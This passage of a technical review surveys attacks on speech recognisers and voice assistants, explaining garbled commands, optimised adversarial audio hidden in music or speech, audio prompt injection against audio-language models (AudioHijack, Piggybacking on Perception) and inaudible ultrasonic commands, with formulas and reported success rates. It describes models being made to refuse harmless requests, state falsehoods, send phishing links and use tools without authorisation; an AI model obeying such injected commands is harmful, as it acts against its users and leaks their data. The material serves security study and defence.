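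The researchers tested 12 systems, seven of them proprietary. Ten were speech recognisers, including services from Google, IBM and Microsoft and open programs such as Sphinx and Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Each recogniser correctly transcribed at least one garbled version of every test phrase, and the researchers produced about 20,000 successful recordings in all. The phrases for most systems were "pay money", "run browser", "open the door" and "turn on the computer". The other two systems were Microsoft services that recognise who is speaking, and both still attributed the garbled recordings to the original person.

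The paper reports a 100 percent success rate for every phrase because the search eventually succeeded each time, but not every garbled recording worked. The team estimates that about 80 percent of one set of 20 fooled the recogniser.

Seven of the recognisers also faced an over-the-air test, with a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone. For six of them, the researchers played the most distorted successful version of each of the four phrases:

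| Recogniser | Phrases recognised |
|---|---|
| Bing | 4 of 4 |
| Google | 4 of 4 |
| Kaldi with a neural network | 4 of 4 |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 |
| IBM | 3 of 4 |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 |

The result for Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, apparently comes from a second attempt. Kaldi failed on all the recordings the researchers first played and succeeded only with less distorted ones. The researchers suspect that its training data contained too little noisy speech. The attacker did not need to know the model, but the model still affected how much distortion the attacker could use.

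DeepSpeech recognised all 15 of the recordings that the researchers picked at random, even though it learns its own features from data instead of using a fixed calculation as Sphinx does. The attack may still have worked because DeepSpeech starts from a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time but normally leaves out phase. A recogniser that learned directly from the waveform would be a harder test of the team's argument.

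Later work helps explain why a single method could work against so many systems. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) surveyed attacks on speech systems and tested whether audio made by gradient-based search against one recogniser also works on another. It almost never did, even between two copies of the same recogniser trained separately on the same data with the same settings. Such audio exploits what one model has learned. Attacks on the feature calculation depend less on the model, because human experts designed that calculation and many systems share it.

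### How hard the 2019 commands were to understand

Abdullah's team relied on established findings about hearing, such as people's tendency to hear broken, irregular signals as noise, instead of running a listening test. They objected that the Mechanical Turk studies could not control the workers' age, first language, hearing or equipment, and said a small study of their own would amount to "merely reporting anecdotes". They also argued that people can pick out speech from added noise quite well, so their own commands should be harder to understand than those of Carlini and colleagues.

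The objection is partly valid, but the earlier studies had workers transcribe plain commands as well as garbled ones. Poor headphones or an unfamiliar accent would lower both scores, so the large gap between them is still some evidence of the garbling's effect. The claim that the 2019 commands are unintelligible remains a prediction because no one tested them on listeners.

That prediction may not hold for reversed speech, the kind the team used most. *Auditory grouping is necessary to understand interrupted mosaic speech stimuli* lists reversal of short stretches among the distortions researchers have used to study how people understand damaged speech, and describes speech perception as robust to severe damage. When Wang and colleagues recreated the reversed commands in 2023, the recordings averaged 0.42 on the STOI scale of predicted intelligibility, lower than commands made by the 2016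 method but far above those made by randomising phase, which scored close to zero. This supports the team's claim that reversal does more damage than the earlier method, but not that people would understand nothing.

Omitting wake words affects the results in the opposite direction. Abdullah's team left them out because assistants tolerate more distortion in wake words, so including them would have made the attack look stronger than it was on ordinary phrases. But a real attack on a waiting device needs a wake word, and the experiments do not show how well a garbled wake word and command would work together.

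### Garbled commands made with a speech synthesiser

The experiments from 2015 to 2019 used phones, microphones and online services, and none played a garbled command to a smart speaker. Wang and colleagues found that by 2023, assistants rarely or never obeyed recreated versions of the 2016 and 2019 commands, although online services still transcribed many of the files.

In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the idea further and did test a smart speaker. They used a text-to-speech synthesiser, which converts written words into linguistic features, an internal representation of what it should pronounce, and then converts these into sound. They disturbed the linguistic features and blurred the resulting speech, searching for sound that differed as much as possible from normal speech while the recogniser still returned the right words.

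Working at this level cut the number of queries needed to attack an online recogniser to about 35, from the 1,500 or more that earlier black-box methods had needed. With the best settings, the method succeeded in 46 of 48 attempts across four commercial services that received the sound as a file. The files also kept working after some updates. After three months, all of them still worked on Amazon's service, and 74 percent still worked on the service of the Chinese company iFLYTEK.

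To test a smart speaker, the researchers made ten commands against Amazon's online recogniser and played them to an Echo Dot from 15 centimetres away. The Echo recognised between three and eight of them, depending on the settings. The researchers played each command up to ten times and counted it as a success if it worked once, so the chance of success on a single play could be much lower. A person at home might also become suspicious after hearing the same strange noise several times.

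Twenty volunteers transcribed the garbled recordings with a word error rate of 80 percent. The rate was 55 percent for the five native English speakers and 88 percent for the others, so a household of native speakers might make out a fair part of a command. The volunteers heard recordings designed for online services, not the ones that the researchers played to the Echo. The study therefore did not measure how well people could understand the garbled commands that the Echo recognised.

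## Commands buried in music, speech and other sounds

An attacker makes a garbled command by distorting a spoken one, and the odd noise that results may give the attack away. To make adversarial audio, the attacker instead starts with a finished recording, such as a song, and calculates a small change that hides a command in it while listeners still hear the song.

### Computing the change

An attacker who knows how the recogniser works can treat this as an optimisation problem:

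minimise ℓ(x + δ, t) while loudness(δ) ≤ τ

- x is the original recording, a list of thousands of measurements for each second of sound.
- δ is the change, a list of the same length. The recogniser receives the sum, x + δ.
- t is the text that the attacker wants, such as "open the door".
- ℓ, the loss, measures the recogniser's error on that text. It is zero if the recogniser gives t a probability of 1, and it rises as t becomes less probable.
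- τ is the limit on how loud the change may be.

The limit keeps the command hidden. Without it, the attacker could make the loss very small by replacing the song with a voice saying "open the door".

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, solved a version of this problem for Mozilla's DeepSpeech. They measured loudness by comparing the peak of the change with the peak of the recording:

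dB(δ relative to x) = 20 log₁₀(largest value in δ) − 20 log₁₀(largest value in x)

If the largest measurement in the recording is 10,000 and the largest change is 100, the result is 40 − 80 = −40 decibels. A more negative number means a quieter change.

The loss depends on how DeepSpeech turns audio into text. DeepSpeech gives a probability to each letter, to the space and to a blank symbol fifty times a second. Software turns a string of these symbols into text by merging adjacent repeats and then deleting blanks, so "aab" followed by two blanks and "b" becomes "abb". Many strings can produce the same text, so the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of those strings.

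Take a recording of only two frames and the target text "a". Suppose the recogniser gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and gives the rest to the blank. Three strings lead to "a":

- "a" twice, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- "a" and then a blank, with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- a blank and then "a", with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The total is 0.8, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 0.22. Engineers use this quantity, known as the CTC loss, to train such recognisers by adjusting the network. The attacker instead adjusts the sound and leaves the network unchanged.

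Carlini and Wagner used gradient descent on the whole recording at once, whereas the 2016 attack on Sphinx had gone frame by frame. Each time they found a change that worked, they lowered τ, the limit on its loudness, and tried again until they could find nothing quieter.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 speech recordings, picked ten wrong sentences for each, and altered the audio to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as each of those sentences. Every altered recording produced exactly the chosen sentence. The changes averaged −31 decibels relative to the original recording, which means their peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They lowered the average to −38 decibels by no longer changing the audio to reinforce letters that already matched the chosen sentence, but those recordings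 were only sure to work with a simpler method of choosing the final text.

Hiding a sentence in five-second clips of classical music took more computing and a louder change than hiding one in speech. The change averaged −20 decibels relative to the music, or a tenth of its peak.

DeepSpeech received all of these recordings as files, and the attack needed complete knowledge of the network. The decibel measure is also only a rough guide to what people hear. It compares the peak level of the change with that of the original recording, so a change gets the same score whether a loud chorus covers it or it falls in the silence between two notes. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the measure may be imperfect and invite readers to listen to the samples.

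### Songs that carry commands

An audio file containing a hidden command is harmless until a loudspeaker plays it near a device. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs because people choose to play music, and because a song on YouTube or the radio can reach many homes without the attacker going near them. They avoided songs whose lyrics resembled the command, since a line about opening a door, for example, might draw attention to the command.

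The researchers targeted Kaldi, whose acoustic model turns sound into a sequence of numbered speech units and whose language model turns that sequence into words. They ran a spoken command through Kaldi and found the smallest part of the sequence that the language model needed to produce the right text. They then used gradient descent to alter the song until the acoustic model produced that part of the sequence from the music.

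The team made more than 200 such songs, which worked every time when supplied as files. For playback over the air, the researchers added random noise during the search to imitate loudspeaker distortion and background sound in a room. These songs worked 96 percent of the time. More than 200 people on Mechanical Turk listened to the songs, and none identified a command, though some may have thought a song sounded wrong.

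Yuan and colleagues kept the song close to the original, accepting that Kaldi would miss the command more often. A two-second command can be repeated many times in a song, and the attacker needs only one copy to work. If each copy has a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because room conditions that spoil one copy will probably spoil the others too.

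### Masking and simulated rooms

Two problems remained after 2018. A single limit on loudness is a poor model of hearing, and a change to the audio that works with one loudspeaker in one room may fail with a different loudspeaker or room.

Two studies in 2019, one by Schönherr and colleagues and one by Qin and colleagues, addressed the first problem with masking. A loud sound makes people unable to hear quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time. Music compression exploits the same effect to discard detail that nobody would miss. An attacker can use it to replace the single limit τ with one that varies:

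strength of δ at frequency f and time n ≤ H(f, n)

H is the level below which the carrier sound hides an added sound at a given frequency and moment. A cymbal crash allows a large change at high frequencies for a fraction of a second, while a pause allows almost none. The attacker can therefore make a fairly strong change overall, as long as it stays below H at each frequency and moment.

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, and Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser from Google. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) states that the attack on Lingvo succeeded in the real world. The survey *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack's robustness to simulated acoustic transformations. This is weaker evidence than a real-world test, because a computer had added the echoes to the file.

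Simulation does help an attacker prepare for a real room. Acousticians describe a room by its impulse response, h, the pattern of echoes that a single click would leave. Combining a recording with h by convolution, which adds up many delayed and weakened copies of the sound, gives a good approximation of how the recording would arrive at a microphone in that room. The attacker can then minimise the average loss over many rooms:

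minimise the average over h of ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ), t)

where ∗ stands for convolution. Imperio, a later attack on Kaldi from Schönherr's group, uses this approach, so the attacker does not have to visit or measure the victim's room. The cost is that one change now has to satisfy many conditions at once, and it usually has to be louder to do so. Masking and robustness therefore pull in opposite directions.

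### Attacking commercial assistants through a substitute

All of these attacks use gradient descent, which requires access to the recogniser's internals, and commercial assistants don't provide that access. *Devil's Whisper* got around this by building a substitute recogniser.

The researchers assumed that a company's online transcription service uses the same recogniser as its assistant, or a similar one. They had a speech synthesiser say the commands they wanted, varied the recordings and sent them to the service. They then trained a small recogniser of their own to produce the same transcriptions. Because they had access to this substitute's internals, they could run gradient descent on it.

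A substitute model alone was not good enough. The team built one for Google's service using a method that had worked against image recognition services. This took about 5,100 queries, and only 25 percent of the audio made on the substitute also fooled Google's service. Similar attacks on image services had reached 90 percent with 800 queries. The researchers therefore combined a substitute built with only about 1,500 queries with a large Kaldi model unrelated to the target, and searched for audio that fooled both. The substitute captured some of the target's particular behaviour on the chosen commands, while the Kaldi model captured more of how recognisers behave in general.

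*Devil's Whisper* fitted its substitute model to the target's answers, then selected the recordings to use against the target. *SoK* found that such audio almost never transfers, but that does not rule out this method, which did not rely on unaided transfer.

The team reports that for 98 percent of its commands, it could make at least one recording that worked over the air against Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo or Microsoft's Cortana. The researchers played a recording up to 30 times and counted it as a success if the device carried out the command at least twice, so a recording could pass while working on only about 7 percent of plays. The 98 percent is the share of commands with at least one successful recording, and the chance that a single play succeeds could be far lower.

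The threat model also assumes the loudspeaker is between 5 centimetres and 2 metres from the device. Within those limits, the study showed that adversarial audio could make a commercial smart speaker act. No participant on Mechanical Turk identified a command after listening once, and none identified "Okay Google, navigate to my home" in the music even after listening twice.

### Changing a request while its user is speaking

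In the attacks so far, the attacker assumes that nobody else is talking. If the owner speaks while the altered song is playing, the recogniser receives both sounds added together, but the attacker computed the changes to the song without accounting for the owner's voice.

AdvPulse (2020) uses the owner's voice as the carrier. While someone is talking, the attacker plays a sound lasting less than a second that changes how the recogniser interprets the speech. The attacker can't know what the person will say or when, so the search for a suitable sound minimises the average loss over many recorded utterances and starting times, and produces one for each target command. AdvPulse targeted systems that choose from a fixed list of command words or speakers. These are easier to attack than a full recogniser because the attacker only has to change the answer from one item on the list to another.

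SpecPatch (2022) deals with recognisers that transcribe free speech, and assumes an alert owner who may repeat a request the device gets wrong. A short patch of sound delivers the attacker's command, and further brief noises, spaced at intervals, prevent the recogniser from transcribing the owner's words. The use of these noises builds on earlier work by Carlini and Wagner, who chose silence as the target text and altered normal speech so that DeepSpeech transcribed nothing. A string of blanks and spaces contains no words, so a noise that raises the probability of blanks can delete a person's speech from the transcript.

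SMACK (2023) lets the change be audible. It alters the rhythm and pitch of a spoken sentence so that people still hear a person saying the original sentence, perhaps with a strange intonation, while the recogniser produces different words. No limit on δ would permit this, because slowing one syllable slightly shifts every measurement that follows it. A small numerical change is therefore only a stand-in for what the attacker needs, which is a sound that people accept as ordinary.

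### From a transcript to a response

The target of these attacks changed as assistants began to use audio-language models. With an older recogniser, the attacker forces it to produce a chosen transcript, and the rest of the assistant acts on that transcript. An audio-language model may produce no transcript, but its response can include instructions to other software. Wang, Kang and colleagues describe the same shift across the research literature, from altering transcription to altering a model's behaviour.

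The new attacks are a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that a user gives to a model, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Text versions hide instructions in web pages or emails. In a sound version, a user might upload a meeting recording and ask for a summary, without knowing that someone has altered it.

The most thorough study of this is on AudioHijack, an attack that Meng Chen's team at Zhejiang University published with partners in Singapore in April 2026. The team names only one earlier study of the problem, a proof of concept on two models that used changes people could hear.

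In AudioHijack, the attacker picks a target response r in place of a target transcript. If r is a correctly formatted instruction to download a file, the software around the model will carry it out. The search minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_adv + α L_pen + β L_att

L_adv is the model's error on the target response. The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so the search averages this error over a set of sample requests. L_pen penalises audible differences, and L_att deals with competition from the user's request. The numbers α and β weight the second and third terms.

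The third term, L_att, relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights each part of its input as it generates the next word. The researchers noticed that their attack tended to fail when most of the weight went to the user's request. L_att is zero when the altered audio receives at least a chosen share of the weight, and grows as the share falls further below that. Averaging over many requests made a larger difference than the attention term. On one model, recordings made for a single request succeeded with other requests between 18 and 65 percent of the time, while those made for many requests succeeded more than 77 percent of the time.

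Some models convert sound into discrete tokens, which blocks gradient descent. A small change in the sound either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it with another, so there is no slope to follow. During the search, the team replaced this abrupt choice with a smooth blend of possible tokens.

Chen and colleagues disguised the change as echo. They passed each short stretch of the recording through its own slightly altered pattern of room reflections, so the result sounds as if it had been recorded in a different room. They did not compare this method with masking, because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes changes that rely on masking.

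### How well AudioHijack worked

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with requests that the search had not used. Average success rates for different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79 to 96 percent. The highest and lowest rates both come from tests of unauthorised tool use, and only three of the models could use tools. The average was 96 percent for making a model run a web search, and 79 percent for making it look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker.

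Voxtral-Mini, a model from the French company Mistral AI, brought the lower average down. It completed the calendar attack only 59 percent of the time, mostly because it often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email. The altered audio still controlled the response in those cases, but the user could stop the email.

SpeechGPT resisted best among the 13 models, with attack success rates of 15 to 42 percent for misbehaviours that did not involve tools. It represents all sound with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in other models of its type. The researchers suggest that the small vocabulary leaves an attacker too few possibilities to search. This is a weak defence because a coarser representation of sound also loses detail that the model could use.

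The team then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents through their online interfaces. It had made the recordings on openly available versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. For each type of misbehaviour, it used 50 recordings that had already worked on the open model used to make them.

| What the attacker makes the agent do | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
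|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give the user a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Use a tool without authorisation | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The unauthorised actions included sensitive web searches, downloads from a site the attacker controlled and emails containing the user's information. In the most informative test, the team attacked Voxtral Small with recordings made on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The attack still transferred, though it did worst when the agent had to reproduce an exact web address. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between unrelated families of models remains insufficient, so people whose device maker publishes no related model are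 safer from this attack.

The study involved no human listeners, so the claim that people can't perceive the change rests on software measurements. For music, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 30 decibels, which means that the music had 1,000 times as much power as the change. But the researchers measured the change against a version of the music to which they had already added natural echo, so the ratio leaves out that echo, which someone who knows the song might notice.

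AudioHijack also requires the attacker to have the architecture and parameters of the target model or a closely related one, and to alter audio that the user, or an agent acting for the user, submits. The study reports no tests over the air or on a phone or smart speaker. An altered 15-second segment worked 97 percent of the time in a one-minute recording but 58 percent of the time in a ten-minute one. Doubling the segment's length raised the ten-minute success rate to 89 percent.

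Recordings sent over the internet usually go through lossy compression, which could destroy the delicate changes that hide a command. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), the attacker addresses this by including a compression system in the search for those changes. The attacker hides the command in speech or music, which then passes through a streaming service, a messaging app or an internet call. This channel is also entirely digital, with no loudspeaker or microphone.

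### Audio-language models attacked over the air

Several studies have played sound to audio-language models through real loudspeakers. Wang, Kang and colleagues judge that success in physical settings is still inconsistent and the experiments differ too much to compare.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from China. They computed a few seconds of background noise that would make the model output a sentence such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The noise worked in every test when they gave the model the audio file directly. They then played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model.

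Without special preparation, the success rate fell from 100 percent to zero. The researchers restored it by distorting the noise at random during the search:

- Shifting the noise in time and adding other noise to it, without the third measure, still gave zero.
- Shifting it in time and removing random bands of frequencies gave 70 percent.
- All three together gave 100 percent.

Removing frequency bands probably helps because small loudspeakers and phone microphones weaken some frequencies more than others, and a command spread over many bands survives the loss of a few. In a further test with "Hey Qwen", telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference.

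These percentages come from ten responses that the model generated with different random settings, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would work in ten different rooms. The attack needed full access to the model. An attempt counted as a success if certain words appeared in the model's output, and the model had no calendar connected to it. The recorded noise stopped working when the researchers changed the recording's sampling rate by a fifth.

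Such attacks are weaker at a distance but can still succeed. In *AudioJailbreak* (2025), a study of sounds that make a model break its safety rules, success rates at three metres ranged from 30 to 70 percent across eight models.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested the situation closest to life at home, in which a third party plays a command while the user is talking to the assistant. They disguised ordinary synthetic speech with methods such as distortion, high speed, dialect and foreign languages. Because these changes are not computed for a particular model, the attacker needs no access to the model. Each command began with a phrase that resembled a notice of a new task, so that the model would give it priority over the user's request.

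The team first mixed the two voices in a file and gave the result to 11 models that could call simulated tools. Averaged over all models, commands in a foreign language succeeded 72 percent of the time and whispered ones 6 percent. Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's command in 69 percent of tests across all methods, the highest rate of any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27 percent, but it carried out only 42 percent of users' requests even without an attack. Its low rate may be due more to trouble recognizing spoken instructions in general than to any ability to reject the attacker's. A better model can pick a faint or foreign voice out of a mixture, which helps a user in a noisy kitchen but also helps an attacker.

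The attack often kept the models from completing the user's own request. The completion rate fell from 76 percent without an attack to 25 percent with one. A user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has reason to suspect that something went wrong, even if the second voice meant nothing to them.

Liu and colleagues then tested the attack through real loudspeakers. At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69 percent with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28 percent with it at a right angle. They also played foreign-language commands to three models from two, three, four and five metres, and ten of the twelve combinations of model and distance succeeded. These results show that the attack can work across a room, but they don't give a reliable success rate because only one attempt was reported for each combination.

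The commercial device that Liu and colleagues attacked was the Doubao AI Smartphone, which has a built-in agent that can operate apps. Twenty volunteers asked it to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played unexpected commands. When the commands were disguised with dialect or similar methods, people often noticed a voice but did not understand the command. In a separate demonstration with an ultrasonic carrier, the phone turned on location sharing in a map app and texted the attacker the link. Liu and colleagues list smart speakers among the devices that still need testing.

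## Commands sent as ultrasound, vibration or light

Garbled commands and adversarial audio rely on how a recogniser interprets unusual sounds, while inaudible commands rely on the microphone. The attacker sends ultrasound (sound above about 20 kilohertz, too high for people to hear), vibration or light, and the microphone turns it into nearly the same electrical signal as a spoken command. The recogniser then transcribes it correctly, as it would ordinary speech.

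The attacker therefore doesn't have to search for a special sound or know how the recogniser works, and a more accurate recogniser offers no protection. Switching to an audio-language model doesn't help either, as the ultrasonic attack on the Doubao phone showed.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Phones and smart speakers mostly use MEMS microphones, which are built on small chips. Sound bends a thin membrane, a circuit converts the movement into a voltage, and an amplifier strengthens it. A filter then blocks frequencies above roughly 20 kilohertz before the signal reaches the analogue-to-digital converter. The filter doesn't stop commands sent as ultrasound, because the earlier components have already produced a copy of the command at audible frequencies.

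An ideal microphone is linear, which means that doubling the sound pressure doubles the voltage. Real microphones come close to this for ordinary sounds but depart from it for strong ultrasound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the departure with a term in the square of the input:

output = A s(t) + B s(t)²

Here s(t) is the sound that arrives, A is the ordinary gain and B is the strength of the squared term.

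Suppose A is 1 and B is 0.1. If the sound pressure alternates between 1 and −1, the output alternates between 1.1 and −0.9, so its average is 0.1. If the pressure doubles, the output alternates between 2.4 and −1.6, and the average rises to 0.4. The filter smooths out the rapid alternation but keeps the average, which follows the strength of the ultrasound. If an attacker varies that strength in step with a spoken command, the filter outputs the command's waveform.

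The same result follows from the algebra. Let v(t) be the spoken command and f the frequency of the ultrasonic carrier. The attacker sends speech riding on the carrier, together with the bare carrier:

s(t) = v(t) cos(2πft) + cos(2πft) = (v(t) + 1) cos(2πft)

Since cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), the squared term becomes

B s(t)² = (B/2)(v + 1)² + (B/2)(v + 1)² cos(4πft)

The filter removes the last part, which lies around twice the carrier frequency. It also removes A s(t), which lies around the carrier frequency itself. What remains is

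(B/2)(v + 1)² = B/2 + Bv + (B/2)v²

The first term is a steady voltage, which carries no sound. The second is the spoken command. The third is a residue that distorts the speech and that some detectors look for. It is fairly weak when v is small. When v is 0.2, for instance, the speech term is 0.2B and the residue is 0.02B.

An AM radio is designed to recover speech from a radio wave in much the same way. The bare carrier is essential, because without it the filter would leave only (B/2)v², which has no term proportional to v. The effect also occurs with two pure tones. Song and Mittal explain in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) that a microphone receiving tones of 25 and 30 kilohertz records a tone of 5 kilohertz, the difference between them.

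Zhang and colleagues measured how much this process distorted the word "Hey" by comparing acoustic features. On their scale, 0 means identical, and recognisers can usually cope with scores below 8. The word scored 3.1 when played through an ordinary loudspeaker and 7.6 when sent by ultrasound. The ultrasonic version was much more distorted, but a recogniser could still be expected to understand it.

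### The first tests on phones and an Echo

Zhang and colleagues tried ultrasonic commands on 16 types of device with seven speech recognition systems, in a laboratory about as noisy as a quiet office. They counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word. Nearly all the devices obeyed, but the maximum distance at which a command worked ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. An Amazon Echo recognised both "Alexa" and "Open the back door" from up to 165 centimetres.

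The differences between devices support the claim that the attack depends mainly on hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 centimetres and an iPhone 7 Plus from only 18, though both ran Siri. Two iPhone SEs of the same design gave similar results. The recogniser also had some effect, as one of the iPhone SEs accepted commands from 30 centimetres with Siri and from 16 with voice search in Google's Chrome browser.

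The iPhone 6 Plus was the most resistant, responding only to "Hey Siri" from 2 centimetres away. Xia, Chen and Xu later investigated why in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*. They played increasingly loud high-pitched tones to it and to an iPhone X. The iPhone X stopped responding linearly at 73 decibels, but the iPhone 6 Plus stayed linear up to 115. They attribute this to a low-gain amplifier, which also left the phone unable to pick up a soft voice from 2 metres away.

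Background noise weakened the attack, especially for longer phrases. In simulated street noise, an Apple Watch recognised an ultrasonic "Hey Siri" 90 percent of the time but "Turn on airplane mode" only 30 percent.

Song and Mittal sent commands from somewhat farther away in a closed meeting room. An Echo 2 metres from the loudspeaker obeyed "Alexa, add milk to my shopping list" in 40 of 50 attempts. An Android phone 3 metres away turned on airplane mode all 50 times. The researchers attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone.

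They also found that multiplying the loudspeaker's input power by 2.6 extended the range against the Echo from 145 to 239 centimetres, a factor of 1.6, which is the square root of 2.6. This fits how sound spreads through air. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance and proportional to the square root of power, so doubling the range takes four times the power.

Squaring also makes the recovered command fade faster with distance than an ordinary voice. Doubling the distance halves the pressure of either sound. This halves the microphone's response to ordinary speech, a loss of 6 decibels, but cuts the speech it recovers from ultrasound to a quarter, a loss of 12 decibels. An ultrasonic command that works well at one distance may therefore fail a little farther away.

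### Why more power makes the sender audible

Loudspeakers are not perfectly linear either. At high power, an ultrasonic loudspeaker produces its own (v + 1)² term, so people near it can hear the command. Roy, Shen and colleagues confirmed this in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2018) by having five volunteers stand at marked places in a building and judge how loud the leaked sound was. DolphinAttack avoided the problem by keeping the power low, which limited its range. Roy and colleagues describe another attack with a 10-foot range, apparently Song and Mittal's, as partly audible.

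To get around this, they divided the signal among several loudspeakers. Suppose one loudspeaker plays the bare carrier, a, and another plays the speech riding on a carrier, b. Squaring a gives only a constant at low frequencies, and squaring b gives only v². But the two sounds combine in the air, so the microphone squares their sum:

(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

Only 2ab contains v, and neither loudspeaker produces it because neither handles both signals. The microphone receives both and recovers the command.

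People might still hear the v² leaking from the second loudspeaker. Roy and colleagues therefore split the speech into narrow frequency bands and played each band through its own loudspeaker. They say this weakens the leakage from each loudspeaker and confines it to frequencies below 50 hertz, where human hearing is poor. They used a computer to choose bands that kept the total leakage as far as possible below the threshold of hearing.

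Roy and colleagues used 61 small loudspeakers to control an Echo, an iPhone and Samsung devices from 25 feet (7.6 metres) away. The amplifier's power limited the range. Their paper opens with an attacker on the street who silently tells an Echo to open the garage. They attacked from outside a house, but only through open windows. When the doors and windows were closed, too little ultrasound got through.

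A later version of DolphinAttack used 40 loudspeakers to attack an iPhone X from up to 19.8 metres away and an iPhone SE from up to 10 metres, according to *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025). This equipment is bulky and needs an external power supply, so it would be hard to use in public without attracting attention.

### A portable sender made with an acoustic metamaterial

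Ning and colleagues tried to make the sender smaller by using an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape, more than its material, determines how sound passes through it. Their 3D-printed structure has a round opening in the middle and a spiral passage around it. Audible sound waves that take different routes through the structure arrive out of step and largely cancel each other out. Ultrasound passes through the central opening, which concentrates it into a stronger beam.

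MetaAttack sends ultrasonic commands using 12 loudspeakers and a printed metamaterial, and the equipment fits in a travel bag. The team tested it on 12 devices, including a fifth-generation Echo Dot, with 30 attempts per device in each round. It succeeded 76 percent of the time on average at 8.85 metres. Without the metamaterial, the same loudspeakers had an average range of 2.72 metres, so the metamaterial accounted for most of the range. Ultrasonic commands therefore still worked on fairly recent products eight years after DolphinAttack.

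The researchers asked 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 to listen for leakage in a very quiet room. A few heard faint or indistinct sounds, but only within half a metre of the device. Including children made the test more demanding, because they tend to hear high frequencies better than adults. Some leakage remains in a beam about 12 degrees wide. Ning and colleagues attribute it to the air, which also responds nonlinearly to very strong sound.

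MetaAttack worked between two buildings 8.5 metres apart, and a person walking through the beam barely reduced its range. But Ning and colleagues acknowledge that solid obstacles such as walls and windows weaken the ultrasound too much for the attack to work. A smart speaker behind a closed window is therefore much safer from this attack than one beside an open window.

### Near-ultrasound from a television

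The attacks described so far need special loudspeakers near the victim. In NUIT, published in 2023, the attacker hides a command in a video, web page or app, and the victim's own television, computer or phone plays it.

Ordinary audio equipment produces little above 22 kilohertz, and Xia and colleagues treat frequencies above 16 kilohertz as inaudible to most people. That leaves only 6 kilohertz for the command. Speech riding on a carrier normally takes up twice its own bandwidth, because it appears once above the carrier and again, as a mirror image, below it. Xia and colleagues save space by sending only one of the two copies. After squaring and filtering, the microphone's output is

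(B/2)[(v + 1)² + v̂²]

where v̂ is a version of v with each frequency shifted by a quarter of a cycle. This still contains Bv, the spoken command, but the residue is now v² + v̂² instead of v².

Zhang and colleagues had rejected carriers just below 20 kilohertz because they expected the microphone's filter to let the carrier through and spoil recognition, and because children can hear such frequencies. NUIT still worked because the assistants ignored the leftover sound above the range of speech, but Xia and colleagues accept that some young people may hear the attack.

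The range depends heavily on the loudspeaker. A Samsung television controlled a first-generation Echo Dot from 3.5 metres and a Google Home from 3.2 metres, with success rates of at least 80 percent. An iPhone XR had to be within 6 or 7 centimetres of them, so a television is a much more plausible source of commands from across a room than a phone.

Xia and colleagues ran these tests in a quiet setting with nothing else on the soundtrack. In a test between two phones, adding loud noise to the soundtrack lowered the success rate for commands from 100 to 30 percent. An attacker using a video would have a better chance with the command in a silent passage. Some compressed audio formats, including MP3, removed enough of the high frequencies to protect Siri, but not Alexa or Google Assistant, whose wake words need less bandwidth.

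In another version of NUIT, a device receives the command from its own loudspeaker. Assistants mute or turn down the loudspeaker about a second after the wake word so that they can pick up the user's request. The command had to fit into 0.77 seconds to work on all four assistants in the study, which is long enough for a quickly spoken "open the door". The attack worked on the Echo Dot but not on the Google Home speakers. The Echo Dot also answered aloud, which could alert the owner, and turning down its volume to quiet the reply would also have weakened the next command.

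### Commands through a tabletop

Ultrasound also travels through solids. In SurfingAttack (2020), the attacker attaches a small vibrating disc to the underside of a table. The vibration spreads through the tabletop into a phone lying on it, where the same squaring effect in the microphone turns the vibration into a speech signal. The attacker doesn't need a clear path through the air, and the victim can't see the disc.

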